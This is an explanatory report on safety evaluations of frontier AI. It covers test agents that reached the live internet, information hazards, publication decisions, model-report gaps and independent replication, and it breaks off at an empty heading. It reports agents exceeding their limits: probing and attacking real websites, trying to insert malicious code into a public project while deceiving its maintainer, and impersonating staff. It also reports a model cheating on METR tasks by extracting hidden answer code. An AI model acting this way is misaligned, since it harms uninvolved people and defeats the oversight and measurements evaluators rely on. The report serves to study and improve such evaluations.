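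The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

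AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had limited effects and several attempts came close to succeeding. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, is a poor guide to how often models behave like this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look as though it had no legitimate solution. But in other runs, agents went outside the exercise even with correct instructions.

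AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. AISI staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

### One contractor, four developers

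The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in many of these cases. It is a security company in Tel Aviv that builds simulated networks and tests AI models in them for several leading developers.

| Models involved | Who ran the test | Why the models could reach the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, four incidents | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
| Google's | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
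| Meta's | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI's, reported on August 4 | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI's, Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Models got past the isolation |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, late July | AISI | Access allowed on purpose |

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the incidents its customers disclosed stemmed from one issue in a single test scenario. Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, and its checks had missed a real website with the same name. Because the environment had internet access, some models targeted the real site. Irregular acknowledges that this happened with models from a few of its customers, so rival developers' models seem to have attacked the same business.

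The single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios and shared only the open connection. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He has a point, especially as Irregular has not published a total number of incidents. Customers can use a count of causes to decide what to repair, but the people whose systems were entered need to know how many victims there were.

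Four developers had arranged their tests separately and ended up with the same mistake. It came to light only in late July, about six months after Anthropic's earliest known case in January; Google's earliest dates from May. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had fixed the faulty settings the same day the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

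These cases do not prove that Irregular is more careless than other evaluators. It tests models for at least four large developers, so one of its errors can surface four times, rather than once as it would in a developer's own laboratory. Its customers could also have caught the mistake. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped.

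Irregular has disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, because somebody may register a matching website after the test is designed.

### How the risk adds up

Even a small risk grows when evaluators run many trials. Let p be the chance that one trial causes serious harm, and suppose that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. Each trial then ends safely with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore

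1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one harmful trial in ten is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. It rises to 26% after thirty trials and passes 50% at the 69th. If p is 0.1%, the chance after thirty trials is only 3%. Nobody knows the real value of p, and it must be very different for a cell-culture exercise and for a cyber agent with an open connection. Whatever the value, a needless repeat adds as much risk as an equally dangerous trial that produces new information.

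It also matters whether p refers to a single run or to a whole trial. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it typically runs thousands of simulations before a developer releases a model. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006. At that rate, 5,000 independent runs would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one harmful run.

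Anthropic's runs were not independent, though. Four of the six harmful runs used the same exercise and reached the same company. When accidents cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but any accident that does happen is more likely to come with others.

A shared contractor has the same effect across developers. Suppose ten developers each run one trial with a 1% chance of an accident that causes serious harm. If they use ten unrelated test environments, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one accident and a 0.4% chance of two or more. If they all use one contractor, and the entire risk comes from a hidden fault that would cause an accident in every trial, there is a 1% chance that all ten have an accident and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of accidents is 0.1 in both cases.

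Irregular's error was less extreme than this, since most runs stayed inside the simulation even with the connection open. But once Anthropic found its incidents, Irregular's other customers had good reason to suspect that their own tests had gone wrong. If each developer had used a separate environment, the others would have learned much less about their own from Anthropic's discovery.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but people can learn from an accident and make the next one less likely. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on July 21 led several organisations to check their own work within weeks. Anthropic began its review two days later and told Irregular on July 27 what it had found. Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July. By the end of August, METR had made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

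If such lessons cut p from 1% to 0.2% after the first ten of thirty trials, the total risk falls from 26% to 13%. More capable models could raise p instead, and if it rose to 2% for the last twenty trials, the total risk would be 40%. AISI acknowledges a similar problem in its own work, where it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

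Lessons don't always reach the next evaluator in time. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026, months after the first disclosures, in a test involving another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff but did not access any private data.

SC Media suggests that customers should require evaluators to keep records showing which past tests used a configuration that later proves faulty. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common way of reporting near misses, covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed and the result. AISI's report already contains most of this, including the number of runs, the models involved and the people affected. Google at first chose not to publish its case because there had been no damage, a policy that keeps other evaluators from learning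 from an error until it hurts someone.

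## What hazardous information do trials produce, and how is it handled?

An accident report mostly helps other evaluators, so there is seldom a good reason to withhold one. The trials themselves are harder to write up, because the details that let an outsider check a result may also help someone who wants to cause harm. The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard to include the potential spread of true information as well as its actual spread, so a file that an evaluator has locked away still counts.

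Bostrom also sorted hazards into types, and *Types of information hazards* collects the definitions. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something potent, even if people could already find it.

### What a trial leaves behind

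A score can show that something is possible, which makes it an idea hazard even though it doesn't explain how to build a weapon. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the atomic bomb in the 1940s, when, on one view, the most valuable secret was that a bomb would work. They worry that a striking result could persuade a government to invest in a weapons programme, cyberattacks or digital repression of its citizens. The comparison is weaker for biology trials today, because newspapers have already written a good deal about chatbots and bioweapons, and another score mostly adds attention. A ranking of chatbots would be worse than a single score, because someone planning harm could use it to choose the most helpful one.

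Sharing scores with rival developers can also cause harm. Dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a company that sees a competitor's results before release may learn that it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other only when a model passes a high threshold, and share more after the model is released.

Test questions and answers are data hazards when they contain an expert's advice on rescuing a failing experiment. Other people could use them to fine-tune a model (train it further), most easily an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter. Publication also spoils the test. A developer may train on the questions accidentally, after collecting them from the web, or deliberately, much as Volkswagen set up its cars to pass emissions tests. A good result then no longer shows what the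 model would do outside the test.

Elicitation methods are useful to anyone with access to a similar model. A prompt that draws out the full ability of a test version may also work on the public chatbot. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution where a method took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. An evaluator who mentions a well-known prompting technique reveals little, because SFist reports that users have already got sensitive information out of chatbots with such techniques.

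Some trials produce a model without safeguards, and anyone who stole it could get harmful output without clever prompts. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between making such a model by standard methods and doing original research to make a model dangerous. They compare the original research to gain-of-function work in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, and think it may need very high security.

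Transcripts combine several of these hazards, since the record of a successful session contains the question, the prompts that worked and the answer. However, Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and many of the answers are false. The chatbots in Active Site's trial, for example, often recommended the wrong DNA sequences. An attacker with only the raw conversations couldn't easily tell good advice from bad. An expert grader's marks show which is which, so a graded transcript is more dangerous than the conversation alone.

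Participants also leave with what they have learned. If someone has practised a technique for eight weeks, an evaluator can't remove that knowledge the way they could delete a file or redact a report.

### When the least cautious group decides

Any group that has a hazardous finding can publish it without asking the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when several people can each take such a step on their own judgement, somebody takes it more often than is best. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises even if all of them care only about the common good.

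Suppose that five groups independently discover the same elicitation method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group thinks carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The method stays secret only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one group publishes is 41%. If the groups voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong for the method to be published, and the chance of that would be below 1%.

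The group that publishes does so because it underestimates the harm, not because it is reckless, and the other four can't reverse its decision. Repeating trials makes the problem worse, because each additional team that learns the method may release it. The 41% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same advisers and always make the same mistake, the chance that any of them publishes is only 10%, but a vote wouldn't lower it.

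A group can partly correct for the curse on its own. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most highly and so may have paid too much. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. For publication, the correction can be large. Suppose a group starts with no view either way, has judgement that is right 90% of the time, and concludes that publishing a finding would do good. The odds that it is right are 9 to 1. It then learns that two equally reliable groups independently judged publication harmful. Each of their judgements divides the odds by nine, leaving 1 to 9, so the group's confidence should fall from 90% to 10%.

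In practice, the group may know only that the others have kept quiet, not why. A lawyer may have objected, or they may never have finished the work. But the possibility of correcting for the unilateralist's curse supports the point in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* that it is a mistake to treat the curse as a flaw inherent in all agents.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage groups from acting alone. Schubert (2022), in a reference entry on the unilateralist's curse, lists some ways to apply it: deciding through a joint procedure, discussing the decision with others before acting, or making a habit of deferring to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* opposes the principle and points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves concede that history does not clearly support it.

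Caution can also lead to the wrong decision. If publication would do good, but each of the five groups has a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that publication will be blocked. A veto is especially risky when one of the groups is a company and the finding would make its product look bad. Majority voting does better in both cases, but evaluators have no common body in which to vote.

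### Limiting the hazard before and during a trial

Evaluators can avoid much of this by choosing a harmless task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial that used harmless proxy tasks. Active Site deliberately chose materials that had no chemical or biological connection to each other. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens and assembled DNA in a harmless strain of *E. coli*. They also used plasmids supplied to them to produce a virus that does not cause disease. The virus carried the gene for a green fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow, so staff could measure part of the result from the light. In the last task, participants measured the RNA for an unrelated human hormone.

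Using a harmless task also makes the write-up safer to publish. Active Site published the goal and pass mark for each task, down to the number of living cells, so another laboratory could set up nearly the same tests. Anthropic could not safely do this with its planning trials, because a rubric for grading attack plans is also a guide to writing a better plan. Planning trials are also harder to replace with a harmless proxy, because a plan to obtain a harmless bacterium would skip many of the obstacles that make a weapon difficult to acquire.

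Keeping the tasks separate means the trial doesn't test whether participants can combine the steps, which is where real projects may fail. Using a proxy also leaves some hazard, because participants still learn the skills.

Active Site recruited participants through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Its published entry criteria covered age, English, availability, inexperience and willingness to follow the rules, but did not include a background check. This seems proportionate for such routine techniques, but it would be too little for a trial in which strangers plan an attack with an unrestricted model.

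During a trial, evaluators can limit who sees what. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the researchers who collected the data had no access to the answers for the private question sets and did not see results until they had finished. Each set had a code name, and the platform hosting the models logged every use of them. These steps were mainly precautions against cheating and bias, but need-to-know rules also reduce leaks. Active Site blocked email and messaging on participants' laptops to prevent outside help, which also made it harder to send anything out.

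Close monitoring also produces sensitive records. Active Site logged chatbot conversations, searches and screen time, and kept participants' notebooks on Google Drive. An ordinary cloud service is reasonable for notes on growing cells, but graded attack plans would need much more secure storage.

Keeping the questions private protects both the public and the test. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers and auditors hold back some tests and check that these tests don't overlap too much with the training material. In the Scale AI trial, some participants found published questions online, which shows how easily a public set can be compromised. But when only the evaluator has seen the questions, nobody else can tell whether they are relevant, difficult or correctly marked.

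### The decision to publish

Before Active Site released its results, an advisory board of ten people with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised it. Shared approval is one practical answer to the unilateralist's curse, since it prevents an enthusiastic research team from overruling everyone else.

Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the developers of the chatbots in the trial. The funders had no authority over how Active Site designed or ran the trial, but their board seats gave them some influence over whether the results were published. There is no sign that they misused it. However, the main finding, that chatbots made no significant difference, was not bad news for chatbot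 companies, so it tested the board less than a result that embarrassed the funders would have.

Scale AI and SecureBio had a more alarming result, which they also published, but only in aggregate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* shows that a chatbot can make up for missing expertise, and its impact statement acknowledges that publishing this could create an attention hazard. The researchers argue that concealing the result would obscure a rapidly changing risk and delay better rules, training and access controls.

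The researchers also found that an outright refusal often deters people less than a plausible but wrong answer, because a refusal is easy to recognise and prompts a determined user to try another route. A malicious reader could learn from this to distrust answers that come too easily. But developers probably gain the most from the finding, because they can't improve their safeguards without learning how people get around them.

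Expert testers have sometimes gone to the press. According to SFist, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described chatbot answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. David Relman said the company whose chatbot he tested had added safeguards afterwards, but he considered them insufficient. Testers who privately warn a company and find its fix inadequate may have no other way to press for changes than to go public.

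Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. That may be true of any single fact, but it is less convincing for an answer that selects the relevant facts and arranges them into a plan, which a novice might not be able to do. A company that considers such answers harmless also has a weaker case for hiding them from outside reviewers.

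### What model reports leave out

Developers publish many of their own results in model reports, or system cards, which leave out much that a careful reader would want. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is a checklist for question sets in chemistry and biology. Its items include how many questions there were, how the developer graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how well human experts did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

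*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed then available. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or one with too little information to assess.

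Reed and colleagues took the best example of each item from any of the three reports and found that developers had met eight of 23 criteria fully, eight partly and seven not at all. Individual reports did much worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its question sets, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any question set was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions.

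Some of the omissions had little to do with danger. The Gemini report left out human experts' scores, although they were available in other publications. When Reed and colleagues added these scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Readers of the original report could see that Gemini had improved on earlier models, but not that it had reached expert level.

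The o3 report shows how the choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they have to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI named the format in its report but did not warn that the easier version might no longer separate the two models, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the models' virology ability had stopped improving.

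Developers have a better safety reason for leaving out example questions, especially from private tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, blacked out, as OpenAI had done in its GPT-4 study.

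Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other people might score the same reports differently. To reduce the effect of personal judgement, two of them independently assessed most of the tests, and they gave the companies a chance to object. Their counts cover only 2025, so they don't show how well reports from 2026 do. Their overall impression, though, was that reports had become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, gave the number of participants and average scores for its trial with biologists.

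The first version of STREAM excludes uplift trials and red-teaming, so such details would not have earned any credit. A developer could meet every criterion without explaining how it ran a trial with human participants.

### Checking work that stays secret

Under STREAM, Reed and colleagues would count an item as met if the developer withheld information for security reasons and a third party vouched for it. For elicitation in particular, they recommend that the developer show the full method to an independent reviewer, who would then publicly confirm that it followed good practice. Such a statement shows that somebody outside the company has looked, but its value depends on the reviewer's competence and independence, and on how much the developer let the reviewer see.

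*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use tiered reports, which give different readers different amounts of detail. Government bodies would receive the most detail, including how the developer trains its models and what training it has planned. Independent experts and other participating developers would learn about test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but would not receive commercially sensitive information about development. Kolt and colleagues admit that this boundary is hard to draw, because a technique for making a model safe can also contribute to its capabilities.

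With a tiered report, outside specialists can find mistakes and ask for further tests. They still depend on what the developer chose to include, because they don't run the trials themselves. The public, who see the least, have to trust that the specialists would object if something was wrong and that their confidentiality agreements would allow it.

Government evaluators can run their own tests, and those with security clearances can compare a chatbot's answers with classified knowledge about weapons that ordinary reviewers cannot see. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs secure handling of information, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. A favourable finding from such a body is better evidence than a developer's own assurance. But if the reasoning is classified, the public can't check it, and a government that wants a thriving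 AI industry may not be entirely neutral.

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. Before a trial, an evaluator can publish the hash of a file containing its answer key and grading rules. Afterwards, an auditor with access to the file can hash it again, and a match proves that the evaluator did not change the file after seeing the results. A match does not prove that the answers are correct or that the questions measure anything dangerous.

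Evaluators can also publish their questions along with hashes of the answers, so that a developer can score its own model without receiving the key. This works badly for short answers. A key to ten questions with four options each has 4^10, or about a million, possible versions, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within seconds and find the one that matches. Adding a long secret string to the key before hashing prevents this guessing, but then only people who have the string can check an answer. Both methods still have the problems that come with making the questions public.

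Active Site used a related advance commitment to assign its participants to groups. The assignment program used random numbers from a public source run by NIST, the US standards agency, and the researchers registered in advance the times at which those numbers would be drawn. An auditor can therefore check that nobody kept rerunning the program until it put the most promising people in one group. This is strong evidence about the assignment, but it doesn't show whether the tasks were good.

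A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. An evaluator could load secret questions and a developer could load a secret model, and both would receive only the score. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program that ran. If the chip's protections hold, this proves that a particular program produced the score from particular files. It doesn't prove that the prompts brought out the model's full ability. It also doesn't show that the developer later released the same model, unless someone compares hashes of the tested and released files.

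Hashes and enclaves cannot confirm what a person did at a laboratory bench. They are most useful for question sets, which are already the easiest trials to repeat. A simpler technical measure would help more with human trials. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version of a model for the length of a study and let researchers use it in a secure environment. Some experts they interviewed had trouble telling which version their participants were using, and one had seen what appeared to be the same model start refusing more requests. With a fixed version, other people could at least be sure which model the trial had tested.

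### The cost of secrecy

In the same interviews, Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, of which nine were public, four were under review and three were unlikely to become public. Three in sixteen is not a rate for dangerous-capability trials, because the studies also covered subjects such as medicine and software engineering. The true share of such trials that never become public may well be higher, since people who have signed confidentiality agreements are probably the least likely to agree to an interview. Of the 53 experts the team approached, 16 took part, and only one of them was from an AI company.

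Even published trials can be hard to interpret. One expert complained that, when reading a developer's model report, it is "often very difficult to know what was actually done" in an uplift study. The expert couldn't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. This is one person's complaint, but it agrees with what Reed and colleagues found for question sets. It is hard to see how these details would help an attacker.

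Paskov and colleagues conclude that research teams have to keep reinventing their methods. A team that can't find out how an earlier trial worked may repeat that trial's mistakes with new participants, or spend months on a question that somebody else has already answered in private. Through interviews, Paskov and colleagues recovered some of this knowledge, including lessons from studies that may never be published, without revealing the hazardous parts.

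Outsiders also have difficulty judging the reasons for secrecy. Some of the three unpublished studies may have been withheld for commercial confidentiality, which does nothing to protect the public. One expert interviewed recommended contracts that guarantee researchers the right to publish, though a team that depends on a developer for access to its model may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract. Another suggested that advisory boards judge the hazards of each study, much as Active Site's board did.

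The main argument for caution is that evaluators can release a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. They may also fail to see which details matter, particularly when an attacker can combine them with details from other papers. Supporters of publication answer that delay can also harm people, if a dangerous model stays on the market while its developer and the government lack evidence that someone else already holds. Meanwhile, attackers can test the same chatbots themselves.

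Secrecy can also mislead people if evaluators publish reassuring trials and withhold alarming ones. Readers would conclude that chatbots give little help with weapons, and governments might relax rules that they ought to tighten. Registering every trial publicly before it starts would reveal that a result was missing, even if the result had to stay secret.

The case for withholding new elicitation methods, graded transcripts and the answers to weapons-related questions is convincing, since few people need to see them. The case is much weaker for a trial's size, its length, the safeguards in force and the overall result. Withholding these details barely hinders an attacker, and other teams need them to tell whether their own trials would add anything.

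## When does a repeat count as independent verification?

A second trial can verify the first only if it could have produced a different result. Two teams that use the same questions, weak prompts or faulty set-up will agree even when both are wrong. A repeat is more valuable the less likely it is to share the first trial's mistakes.

### What a second negative result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model gives people serious uplift. A test detects serious uplift 70% of the time when it exists, and clears a safe model 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would clear 60 of the dangerous ones and 720 of the safe ones, so a model with one negative result has a 60 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or 7.7%.

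A second team then tests the 780 cleared models with an equally good test. If its errors are independent of the first team's, it clears 18 of the 60 dangerous models and 648 of the 720 safe ones, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous falls to 2.7%. If it always copies the first result, it clears all 780 and the chance stays at 7.7%, although the public now has two reassuring reports. If it copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance falls to 5.4%, which is less than half the reduction from fully independent testing.

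A team that copies half the time raises half as many alarms as a fully independent team, 57 instead of 114. But when it does raise one, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 37%, because the team can only disagree when it isn't copying. If real evaluators behave at all like this, it makes sense to trust a warning from an evaluator with close ties to a developer as much as one from an independent evaluator, but to trust its reassurance less.

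A better second test would help more than one of the same quality. If the second team were independent and detected 90% of cases of serious uplift, its negative result would lower the chance of danger to 0.9%.

Nobody knows these probabilities for any real trial, let alone how often two teams' errors coincide, but it is often possible to see what the teams share. For example, Anthropic and SecureBio both use the Virology Capabilities Test. If they agreed about a model's score, that would be good evidence that both had run the test properly, but it wouldn't show whether the questions measure danger.

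### When a retest changed the answer

Weak elicitation is an easy error to share, because a team that follows a published method inherits its limits. One case began with Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests that included small programs with deliberate flaws. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to find an input that would overflow its allotted memory and change a value elsewhere in the program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

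Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran two groups of the tests. Meta's prompt had given the model a whole program and asked for a single answer, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, gave it a debugger and other tools, and allowed up to 20 separate attempts. Their software checked each attempt automatically. GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score rose to 1.00.

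They could also tell why the score had risen, because they had first repeated Meta's procedure. With the original prompt and one attempt, they got 0.02, close to Meta's figure. Twenty attempts with that prompt raised the score to 0.20, while a single attempt with the tools and space to reason raised it to 0.71. The Los Alamos trial changed everything at once, so it couldn't be compared with Anthropic's in this way.

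Retesting also exposed a flaw that had made some of Meta's tests too easy. On a second group of tests, which required the model to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that several of the programs had an unintended and much simpler way to crash. Without that shortcut, the score was 0.55.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, cites this as a case in which Meta's tests seemed to rule out dangerous abilities but didn't. That is fair, though the model whose score rose from 5% to 100% was a rival's. Glazunov and Brand thought AI tools needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to security researchers' daily work. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (August 2024) reported no breakthrough in the ability of Meta's own Llama 3 405B to exploit flaws in similar puzzles. So Meta's conclusion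 may well have been right in 2024, but a test on which the same model can score either 5% or 100% was poor evidence for it.

A new scoring rule can change a result as much as a new method. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model could do AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) similarly reports that the model's average performance on machine-learning research was below the human baseline, but that its best attempt beat the best human expert's solution in two cases.

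Both ways of scoring are valid. An average describes what a user gets from one try, and a best-of-several score describes what a user might get by trying repeatedly. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. The best-of-several score matters more in hacking, where an attacker can see which attempt worked, than in biology, where a novice may be unable to pick the one good protocol out of ten. DeepMind did its recalculation itself, so it was not independent verification. But an outside team that kept to one attempt per task would probably have confirmed the lower score and left readers with the wrong impression.

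Outside testers have sometimes got higher scores from a model than its developer did. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these examples, so they show that large errors happen but not how often.

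### Does the developer's interest explain the low scores?

An alarming result may delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so a developer has a reason to stop trying to raise the score once it looks reassuringly low. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks, where a high score helps to sell the product, is consistent with incentives affecting results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that third parties often get substantially lower scores than developers report, and that developers frequently use non-standard prompts. In 2025 Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released.

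So developers evidently know how to get high scores when they want them. This doesn't prove that they hold back on tests of dangerous abilities, because those tests often need more specialised tools than ordinary benchmarks, and a developer in a hurry may do a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities. Whatever the cause, a low score on a danger test needs outside checking more than a high one, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is.

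Even an evaluator with no stake in the answer has choices to make. In June 2026 METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it treated these attempts:

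| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. If another evaluator ran the same tasks and also counted cheating as failure, it might well report about 11 hours too, which would look like confirmation. An evaluator that counted cheating as success would seem to contradict METR, even if the model had behaved the same way.

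METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but it made METR's conclusion less independent of OpenAI than its test had been.

### How many people would a convincing repeat need?

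Chance can give even an honest and skilful team a wrong result, especially in a small trial. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about half of published claims hold up when researchers test them on new data. Uplift trials are also experiments on people, and many have been much smaller than Active Site's, so there is little reason to expect their results to hold up more often.

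Active Site's main comparison shows how large a trial has to be when success is rare. A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when there is one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* puts the trial's power at about 36% if chatbots doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them. The trial would therefore have failed to detect a real doubling nearly two times in three.

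The number of people a better trial would need follows from a standard approximation:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with a chatbot, and z₁ and z₂ are set by the test's significance level and power. In Active Site's trial, the internet group's success rate was 6.6%, or odds of 0.071. Doubling those odds to 0.141 gives a success rate of 12.4%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. The formula gives about 315 people per group, or 630 in all. That is roughly four times as many as in Active Site's trial, and would cost nearly $8 million if the cost rose in proportion.

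Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter cut-off of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. A study using that cut-off would need nearly 600 people per group, by the same one-sided calculation.

Four separate trials of Active Site's size could supply enough participants, but only if somebody combined their data. If chatbots really do double the odds and each trial has 36% power, there is a 55% chance that at most one of the four will show a significant effect. Someone who only counted the significant results would then probably conclude that chatbots don't help, whereas a single analysis of all the participants would detect the effect about 80% of the time.

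Low power also limits how reassuring a negative result can be. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that chatbots double the odds of success and an 80% chance that they do nothing. With 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a trial that finds no significant effect lowers the 20% only to 14%. If the possible effect is a tripling of the odds instead, the same result lowers the 20% to about 7%. Active Site's trial is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

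### What one site can get wrong

More participants would not fix a problem in the design. Active Site ran its trial at one laboratory, and some of its decisions could have affected the outcome. It banned participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, which a determined amateur would do. On the second day, after few people passed the pipetting exercise, it relaxed the standard for moving on to the next tasks. After the trial ended, but before the researchers knew which group each participant was in, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original.

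Active Site disclosed these changes and had reasons for them, and there is no sign that they favoured either group. But so few people completed the core sequence that a laboratory with different rules might have got quite different numbers. Kelly and colleagues think a single study should be taken as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and AI system, not about AI in general.

For this reason, four trials at four laboratories would be better than one trial four times as large. The laboratories would have to agree on what counts as success, or nobody could combine their results. They should vary the choices Active Site might have got wrong, such as the ban on home study, but each should change only a few things. If the laboratories all used Active Site's instructions and pass marks without question, they would repeat its design errors.

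### Independence from the developer

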